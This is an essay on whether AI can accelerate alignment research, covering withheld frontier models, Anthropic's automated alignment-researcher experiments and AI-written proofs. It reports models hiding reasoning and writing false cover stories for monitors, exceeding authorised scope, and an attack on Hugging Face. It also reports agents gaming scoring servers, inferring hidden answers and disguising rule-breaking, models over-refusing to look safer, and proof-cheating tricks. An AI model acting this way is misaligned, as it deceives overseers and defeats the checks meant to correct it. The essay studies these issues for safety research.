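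The pattern continued in the autumn, when Google withheld its most powerful model from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026) and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 led an independent ranking of models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

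Anthropic also kept a version, Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A theorist of agency loses almost nothing by using the public version. If companies only ever withheld hacking and biology skills, Wentworth's advice would be sound for agent foundations.

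Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The sources were mostly anonymous, but one piece of evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Theorists would want help with this kind of abstract reasoning, but the mathematician who had access to the model worked for the company.

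Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Mills also describes a possible compromise, in which companies keep their best models internal but let outsiders benefit from them through products for science, mathematics and other fields. Alignment theorists might get help that way, if a company thought it worthwhile to make a product for their work.

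The harm from a delay depends on the length of the window. Suppose outsiders get each level of capability three months after the companies do. With a two-year window, the 20-year program's chance of finishing in time falls from 35 to 32 per cent. With a six-month window, outsiders lose half of the added work, but there was little of it. These figures assume that a three-month-old model is almost as good as a new one. If Ruthenis is right about accelerating progress, the losses are larger.

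Teixeira's argument about computing power is weaker for theory than for most research. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), $100,000 buys roughly 1.9 billion words, ignoring the charge for input. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 60 years to get through them. Much of the output would be the model's own working, which nobody would need to read, but a small group of theorists would probably still run out of time to judge the results before it ran out of money. Teixeira is probably right about experiments that train large models.

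Teixeira also argued that the pace of alignment research matters only relative to capabilities research, since finishing sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives even sooner. Wentworth called this silly, but the shrinking-window formula supports Teixeira, because AI's help adds nothing if both kinds of research speed up equally. Even so, theorists need to win over company leaders only by the end, not before they begin.

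Models that anyone can download would weaken the companies' control over access, since researchers could keep running them on their own machines even if the companies stopped selling access. Ruthenis expected such models to become scarcer. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek, a leading publisher of downloadable models, adopted a policy that makes public download of its future advanced models depend on a risk assessment. DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from access through its own servers, and it has not announced that it will close any particular model.

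### Whether the theory is worth leaving

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he thought that short timelines cut the usefulness of such work by "probably a factor of 10", and he asked what else its authors could have done with the time.

Charbel-Raphaël gave no calculation for the factor of 10, but the simple model can produce a similar one. If there is an even chance that anybody assigns AI to the same 20-year program, its chance of finishing in time is 76 per cent when the median arrival date is 40 years away. The chance falls to 27 per cent, about a third as high, with a median of eight years, and to 8 per cent, about a tenth as high, with a median of four. So his figure is reasonable for someone who expects transformative AI very soon, and too pessimistic for someone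 who expects it in eight years. Short timelines do devalue long research in this model, though much less than the simple view implies, so Nesov's title claims more than his argument can support.

A tenfold loss might still leave theory worth doing if the alternatives were poor, but Charbel-Raphaël thinks safety work on present AI systems and work on policy and international coordination are good alternatives. The research group Forethought takes a mixed view of the general question. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now among the most valuable work on short timelines, but warns that people can't always postpone long-timeline work without losing something.

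Handing off a theory takes some people much longer than others. Someone who has spent ten years on a theory could, in a few months, write down most of what an AI researcher would need. A student starting today might need years before having anything to hand over, and could do useful experimental work instead. Nesov's argument is therefore a better reason for existing theorists to write up what they know than for many new people to join them.

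Charbel-Raphaël's worry that a hand-off could entrench a mistaken theory is harder to answer. AI researchers who start from a flawed framework may spend the available time elaborating it, and he suggests giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and ways of checking results. If AI labour is plentiful, people can reduce the danger by having some AI researchers develop the human theory while others start from the problem alone. Dividing the work this way doesn't help if the human judges all learned the subject from the same theory and prefer work that resembles it. It also doesn't show whether the human theory improves the AI's work, though Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers provide some evidence on that.

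Charbel-Raphaël also suspects motivated reasoning. Researchers who have invested in slow theory would welcome an argument that it still matters, and a commenter, Haiku, dismissed the essay as "just cope". The suspicion is fair, but people who do experimental safety work have a similar motive to believe that theory is a waste of time. Possible bias is a good reason to ask advocates of theory for evidence that an outsider can check, such as a problem that AI solved faster because of their earlier work.

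### Whether the AI would be a safe tool

Kabir Kumar objected that the argument assumes AI able to help greatly with long research will have little agency, or tendency to pursue its own aims. The commenter TAG replied that this was possible because current AI was like that. The reply looked reasonable in April 2025 but is much weaker now. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Mills reported that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models also carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

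Nesov's argument can hold even if the AI has aims of its own, as long as it works honestly on the problem it is given. A model that breaks rules elsewhere may still produce a correct proof, and people who can check the proof need not trust the model. The maintainers of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said they had verified the Riemann proof. Exame added that this confirms one piece of mathematics and does not settle whether the model is safe in other uses.

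Decision theory offers fewer such checks. Researchers rely on an AI's judgement when it chooses a question and when it answers one, and an unfinished human theory reduces only the first kind of reliance. An AI that wanted to mislead people could still return a subtly wrong answer, or use the theory's own terms to make the answer look familiar. Nesov acknowledges the need for human direction but says little about dishonest work. A commenter called Kajus observed that the whole idea depends on whether people can trust the future AI.

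Some research may be unsuitable to hand off to AI. A commenter, Mis-Understandings, gave the examples of methods for hiding things from AI and any work that is hard to explain or judge, arguing that people should assume less good faith in AI researchers than in human ones. Manheim thought such topics were still worth investigating with AI, but accepted that the standard would have to be higher. It seems sensible to keep at least the tests used to decide whether to trust an AI researcher out of that researcher's reach.

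### What a usable hand-off contains

Mis-Understandings thought the most important things would be a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. An AI researcher would also need to know what the problem is and what people have already tried.

One well-known problem, for example, is to design an AI that lets people switch it off but doesn't try to bring the shutdown about. One idea is to arrange its rewards so that it does equally well whether or not people switch it off. The AI then has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch in working order. A researcher who didn't know about this flaw could easily propose the same idea again. A good hand-off would state the problem mathematically, include any design that works in a restricted setting, and record exactly where the equal-reward idea fails. It would also supply simple imaginary situations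 in which a correct design must leave the switch working and still do useful work.

Research groups already publish lists of questions that others can take up. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, sets the goal of understanding how training shapes the way a model generalises, or behaves in situations unlike its training. It lists several causes of failure, including unfamiliar inputs, a badly specified reward and failed human oversight. An AI researcher can use such a goal to decide where to look, but somebody must still turn it into questions with recognisable answers. In agent foundations, finding the right question may be most of the work, and it is the kind of long task that is hardest for AI.

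Partial results need to include their assumptions and the reasons for choosing them. A definition of agency that seemed natural in 2015 may have been a compromise to make a proof easier, and an AI that doesn't know this may treat the definition as a fixed part of the problem.

Without tests of success, an AI researcher may produce a lot of work that nobody can evaluate. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how* explains why such tests are hard to design. People can train AI on tasks they know how to grade, but must then hope that it does equally well on tasks they can't grade. The essay suggests keeping alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of an AI's training data, then seeing how much of it the AI can rediscover.

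Only a developer can run that test properly, because released models have already been trained on the research. Fable 5.2's knowledge, for instance, extends to June 2026. A small group of theorists could run a simpler version by giving an AI a problem the group has solved but not published, along with the earlier steps, and checking whether it finds the result. The group could also test whether its notes help by giving them to some copies of the AI and giving others only the question. Success would still be weak evidence that the AI could solve problems the group can't.

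Researchers who leave a theory unfinished can help the AI that continues it by recording which approaches failed and why. Failures are seldom published, so AI trained on published work will know less about them than the researchers do. Recording them takes little effort, and it partly addresses the worry about entrenchment, because a theory is easier to abandon when its known faults are documented. The reasons for a failure are more useful than the fact of it, because they help an AI judge whether to try the approach again. An approach that failed because the calculations were too long for people might suit an AI very well, while one that failed because it answered the wrong question will fail again however fast the researcher is.

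Theorists should also start with steps that AI can't shorten much, such as deciding what they want a definition to capture and getting others to agree on it. One commenter compared this to research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data on slow processes. People can collect data now that will be useful to AI later, and which AI won't be able to collect retroactively. Mis-Understandings similarly noted that a hand-off favours approaches in which people can do the hard part first. For a theory of agency, that may mean spending the remaining years finding out whether its central idea is sound, and leaving most of the theorems to AI.

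## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments in which copies of its Claude models worked on an alignment problem for days with little human help. A computer could score every attempt, so the experiments tested the metric-driven research that Carlsmith expected to be easiest to automate. They give some idea of how large the speed-up k might be for such research, and of what could keep it small.

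### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than they are. Researchers can't test methods for this directly yet, so they use a small AI model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the smarter AI. The small model, or weak teacher, labels a set of training examples and gets many of them wrong. Researchers then train the larger model, or strong student, on those labels and measure how well it does. If the student only imitates its teacher, it will learn the teacher's mistakes. But it has already learned more about the subject, so it may infer the intended labels and do better. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision. The Superalignment team published a paper on it in December 2023, and Leike is one of the people behind Anthropic's first experiment.

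Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is 1, which means the student does as well after training on the teacher's labels as it would after training on correct ones. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct labels. If the student is right 70 per cent of the time after training on the teacher's labels, the method has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

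The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student had 4 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, which kept each training run under two hours. The student's main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Wen and colleagues held back two other tasks, judging whether maths solutions and computer code were correct, to test whether methods found on the chat task would transfer.

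### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result on the chat task was 0.23. The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work. Each agent had an isolated computing environment, ready-made code for training models, and the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and a separate server scored their attempts without revealing the correct labels.

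The team gave each agent only a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time.

The two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days, a combined 112 hours, or about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The two efforts were closer in cost. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its August experiment, and at that rate the $18,000 spent on the agents would buy 120 hours of human work. The agents recovered four times as much of the gap for about the price of the two researchers' time.

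Wen and colleagues worried that the agents might reach high scores by piling up tricks that would work only on this task, so they measured the length and complexity of the agents' code over time. Complexity rose with the scores at first, then stayed roughly level while the scores kept rising. The agents often removed parts of a method to see whether it still worked, and dropped the parts that made no difference.

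### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, scored 0.78. Its central idea is that the student should trust the teacher more on some examples than on others. It works as follows:

1. Before any training, the student judges each pair of chat replies several times, for instance with three wordings of the question and the replies in both orders. Its average judgment serves as a first guess.
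2. For each pair, the program records how confident the teacher was, which way the student leaned, how much the student's judgment changed with the wording, and whether student and teacher agreed.
3. The program estimates how often the teacher errs on pairs with those characteristics. It has no correct answers to check against, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave, taking the student's guesses into account.
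4. It combines the student's guess with the teacher's label, giving the label more weight where the teacher seems reliable. The result is a probability that each reply is the better one.
5. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's original labels.
6. The trained student is now a better judge than it was at the start, so the program repeats the estimate with the student's new judgments and corrects the labels again.

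Suppose the student thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that reply A is better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90 per cent of the time on pairs like this one, the probability that A is better falls to 21 per cent and the student switches to B. If the teacher is right only 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 61 per cent and the student still prefers A.

Statisticians would recognise every step of this method, but some of the other methods were less familiar. Wen and colleagues called one of them "alien". It scores each example mainly by how well the teacher's label fits the way the student already groups similar texts, then discards the lower-scoring half. The agents succeeded in several research directions that the team had expected to fail.

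Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for methods already selected by score. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation to become harder if developers reward the agents only for results, because the agents will then have no reason to keep their methods simple enough for people to follow.

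### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents' best method transferred well to maths, where it scored 0.94, and less well to coding, where it scored 0.47. Even the coding score was double that of the human-tuned methods. The second method the team tried scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at judging code. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer on code than on maths. In these tests the team could adjust a method's settings but not add or remove parts.

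The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best configuration improved the model's score on unseen data by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues think this happened because the model had to choose between replies by giving a single letter, and the preferences it expressed this way were too weak to correct the labels. Letting it reason before answering might have worked better, but they had not tried that.

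The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasises this failure and, like Anthropic's summary, calls the method the best one. The full report identifies it as EM Posterior, which was only one of the best. Another method scored 0.93 on the chat task, and the top score was 0.97. So nobody has shown that the agents' most successful method fails on a commercial model, though it matters more for alignment that nobody has shown any of their methods working on one.

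### How the agents exploited the scoring

The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They noticed accidental patterns in the data and used them to bypass the teacher. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also repeated a training run from many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. They worked out some of the hidden answers from how the score changed between attempts.

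None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. When they changed the set-up to prevent the tricks, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, and that the tricks do not invalidate the results. Even without cheating, the best of many attempts on the same test tends to be partly lucky, so 0.97 is probably a little too high. The maths and coding scores are better evidence, because the agents found the methods without using those tasks. On maths and coding, however, some methods that relied on accidental patterns also did well on test questions that were harder or came from other sources, so testing on different data is not always enough. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying methods on entirely new tasks.

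### Ten failures with public tests

In the August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make other models behave better. Chen and colleagues chose ten common alignment failures that had public tests. For each failure, they picked a small open model that was prone to it and kept one test hidden from the Claude agents.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Longer conversations in which the user pushes back |
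| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick | A different family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps for needless advantage | Games the agents had not worked on |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | New situations that reward deception |
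| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of what the user wants | Text adventures that set points against ethics |
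| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Four AI agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five other agents, all running Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. An AI monitor checked the code, and a second check compared the paper with the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent shared the score with the others and started again.

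The monitor barred each agent from training the small model on the tests or on text written by the agent itself or any larger model, so the agent could not simply have the small model copy Claude's good behaviour. The monitor also required the agent to write its paper before seeing any results, which prevented it from inventing an explanation afterwards.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests per failure. On each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these figures as a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root (the cube root for three tests). A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 57. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent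 could not do well by improving results on only the easiest test.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. Models trained with their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and rates the worst thing the audited model does. Nobody had used these audits to choose the methods, so they are a stricter test than the hidden ones. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

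### Limits of the August results

Gains on one test mostly did not carry over to others. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt injection test, they closed 71 per cent of the gap on it but only 2 per cent on a second test, and made the model worse on the third. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, agents also made almost no improvement on tests they had not worked on. Agents therefore need several different tests, which somebody has to build.

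The check for whether training had damaged the models' other abilities was also weak. It rejected a method only if a score in maths, general knowledge or following instructions fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing has changed.

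High scores didn't always mean safer behaviour either. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri rating of 7.5, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The final part of the search may have improved the score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues checked this for only two failures, so they treat it as an open question.

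An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in some it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which tended to reveal what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may reveal less.

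The paper's title has changed to fit these limits. The August version, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already understand well enough to measure. The restriction matters because an agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that happens too rarely for a test to catch.

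### Aligning larger models

In two further runs, agents tried to fix a set of ten safety problems all at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The average Petri rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. Fixing one problem seldom made another much worse. The agents were limited because a model can look safer by refusing more requests. On the smaller model, one attempt scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests.

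Anthropic also tried the method on a model close to one of its products. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training procedure. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its usual procedure.

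The efficiency figure is a misleading measure of how much research was saved. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same score Anthropic used to compare the two models, while Anthropic's normal training must address many problems the audit does not cover. The early model had also received some training relevant to alignment. But this result is more encouraging than April's 0.5 points, because a weaker model found something that worked on a slightly stronger one. Aligning each new generation of models is the same kind of problem, though the gap in ability may be wider.

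### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 proposals for training methods, covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to write each one. Chen and colleagues turned each proposal into code, trained a model with it three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

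The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents closed an average of 85 per cent over several runs. Anthropic presents these two figures together, but they compare a typical human proposal with the best method from a long search. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

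There are several reasons why this is not a like-for-like contest:

- The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not fix or tune them. The agents learned from every attempt and could read each other's results.
- The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of those will have been lucky, so picking the highest score overstates how good the method is.
- A good idea could score zero if its first version damaged the model's other abilities or failed to improve one of the tests. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.
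- Researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time and resources, and stronger reasons to try hard.

The two winning ideas on deception suggest how much the chance to iterate mattered. The small model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but would say otherwise if a user offered a tip for a pleasing answer or planted a false statement in the conversation. The best human proposal was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agents' best method did this too, then added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. These pairs taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user wrote. A researcher who had seen the first version fail might well have made the same addition.

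Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They do not treat it as a direct comparison. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips for training, compared with $150 for the researchers.

### Whether human direction helps

Directing the agents helped a great deal in April. The nine agents given different starting directions improved faster and reached a higher final score than nine undirected agents. The undirected agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, though they still scored almost three times the human result. The directions had to be vague. In preliminary trials, giving the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand made the results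 much worse, and so did requiring them to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without such a sequence, agents tended to test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one of the human proposals with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it after a fair trial if something else worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

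A separate trial on jailbreaks more closely repeated what had worked in April. Some teams of five agents started with five different human ideas, some shared one idea, and some had none. The teams with five ideas explored more approaches at first, but after about 20 attempts they too converged on one family of methods. The teams with no human ideas finished highest, although the differences could have been due to chance.

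These findings may be compatible. April's directions mostly kept the agents on different approaches and gave little guidance about what would work, while August's ideas came with full instructions. In April the known methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents who all fell back on familiar approaches were likely to get stuck. In August the published research already contained good methods for most failures, so there was less harm in agents choosing the same ones. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their attempts used one published technique. The August finding also rests on far more runs, since Wen and colleagues compared only one directed team with one undirected team.

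Chen and colleagues note that their comparison does not test whether human ideas help in general, because every agent could read the survey of human research. The survey may have helped. In a trial on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29 per cent of the gap and agents without one closed 21 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run and results vary a lot between runs. The August result is discouraging for the proposal to leave unfinished theories to AI researchers, but it is weak evidence, since eight hours of thought about a published problem is very different from years of unpublished work on an obscure one.

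Human direction might still help by pushing the agents toward less conventional methods. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The winning method against power seeking did much better in the Petri audits than the ordinary run's winner, but the winning method against sycophancy did worse.

### What the experiments imply about the speed-up

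Neither experiment measured k. Measuring it would require comparing how long people and agents take to reach the same result, from defining the problem to trusting the answer. The researchers in April never reached 0.97, so nobody knows how long they would have needed. In August the agents took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, but these times aren't comparable because the researchers were writing proposals while the agents were running experiments.

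The experiments show that agents can take over most of the work of proposing, coding and testing methods once there is a good way to score the results. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck will move to designing the tests. Building the August tests took a lot of human judgment. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every test they considered, and note that tests need replacing as models improve.

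Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, with four spent building tests, five trying out methods and one checking the results. If agents do the trials in one week, the project takes six weeks, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the tests already exist, agents cut the work from six weeks to two, which is three times as fast. Metric-driven research may therefore speed up greatly on familiar problems while researchers discover new problems at nearly today's pace.

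The speed-up may not last. In the week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best solution about halfway through, and their next 112 attempts produced nothing better. More agents or more days would probably have added little without better tests or a different training set-up. This run fits well with Bostrom's prediction that progress will be rapid at first and then slow as the easy problems run out.

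Experiments will also take longer for the problems that matter most. An agent in August could try a method in half an hour on one chip. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to see it. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In that case, c would exceed k in the shrinking-window formula, and AI's help would be a net loss for alignment. This kind of automated search works on any goal with a score, and Anthropic acknowledges that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capabilities research does.

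The experiments provide even less evidence about W, the total work required. Closing most of the gap on ten sets of tests does not mean that most of the alignment problem is solved. The UK AI Security Institute also argues that errors would go unnoticed in research without such tests.

Wen and colleagues hope that solving their first problem would help get around this. If a student could reliably learn good judgment from a poor teacher, people could train AI to assess things they assess poorly themselves, such as whether a research project is well planned. AI could then supply the missing score for some conceptual research. This would require a method that works on large models and on tasks unlike those it was developed on, and the trial on Sonnet 4 did not produce one.

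## AI-written proofs and the Alignment Research Center's theory

Anthropic's agents made progress because a computer could score every attempt. Most theoretical work can't be scored this way, but a computer can check a mathematical proof, which is nearly as useful. If AI speeds up slow theoretical work anywhere, it should be in mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's program is largely mathematical, and AI systems produced so much mathematics in 2026 that we can judge how much the center might gain.

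### What a proof checker verifies

In Lean, the language mathematicians used to verify the Riemann proof, an author states a theorem formally and then writes a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds or who wrote it.

The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a company wants to prove that its software never sends customers' data to strangers, and defines a stranger as anyone on a certain list. If somebody forgot to fill in the list, the theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the software may be sending the data anywhere. Only a reader who knows what the company meant will find the mistake in the definition.

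Adamczewski and Bloom mention a milder case from mathematics in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Another team had run a proof-searching AI on 353 formal versions of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. One question used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The AI disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third.

An AI can also cheat to get a proof accepted, for example by quietly redefining a term, assuming the result, or switching off the kernel's check. A program called Comparator blocks these tricks by comparing the theorem with a trusted copy, allowing only Lean's three standard axioms, and running the whole proof through the kernel again. People must still trust the kernel, Comparator, the isolated environment in which both run, and their own translation of the question into Lean.

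A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The computer therefore never checked the argument that people read in the paper.

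### Results on 68 open problems

AI's ability is hard to judge from announcements. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes but not failures, and often omit how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost and how much people helped. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, designed their benchmark to avoid this. Bloom went through 652 open problems and chose those he thought most interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures in Lean. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

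Each AI model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These brought its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

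| Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large must the numbers in a set be if no two of its subsets have the same sum? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
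| How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Which growth rates can occur for networks that avoid a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. Its speed-up over human mathematicians was therefore enormous on a few problems and absent on most. Erdős posed the first question in the table in 1931, and one of Astra's successful attempts took 27 hours. An average speed-up would mean little here, and it is more accurate to say that AI can now take over some steps of a mathematical program almost completely. In the simple model, this is a claim about a, the share of the work that AI speeds up.

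That share is growing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. In the summer, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. But the 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost, so they can't be compared with Astra's two. The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because a model sometimes has to rebuild standard results missing from Mathlib before it can write a proof in Lean.

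### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems.

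About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some results without a formal proof may have flaws. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that no computer has checked.

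Mathematicians outside OpenAI have confirmed far fewer results than the company has published. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study said that its involvement does not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by the group, probably because Engadget misunderstood the group's role. The Lean check is the main reason to believe most of the formally proved results. Epoch AI also counts several of them as solutions to problems on its list, which is a further reason to believe those.

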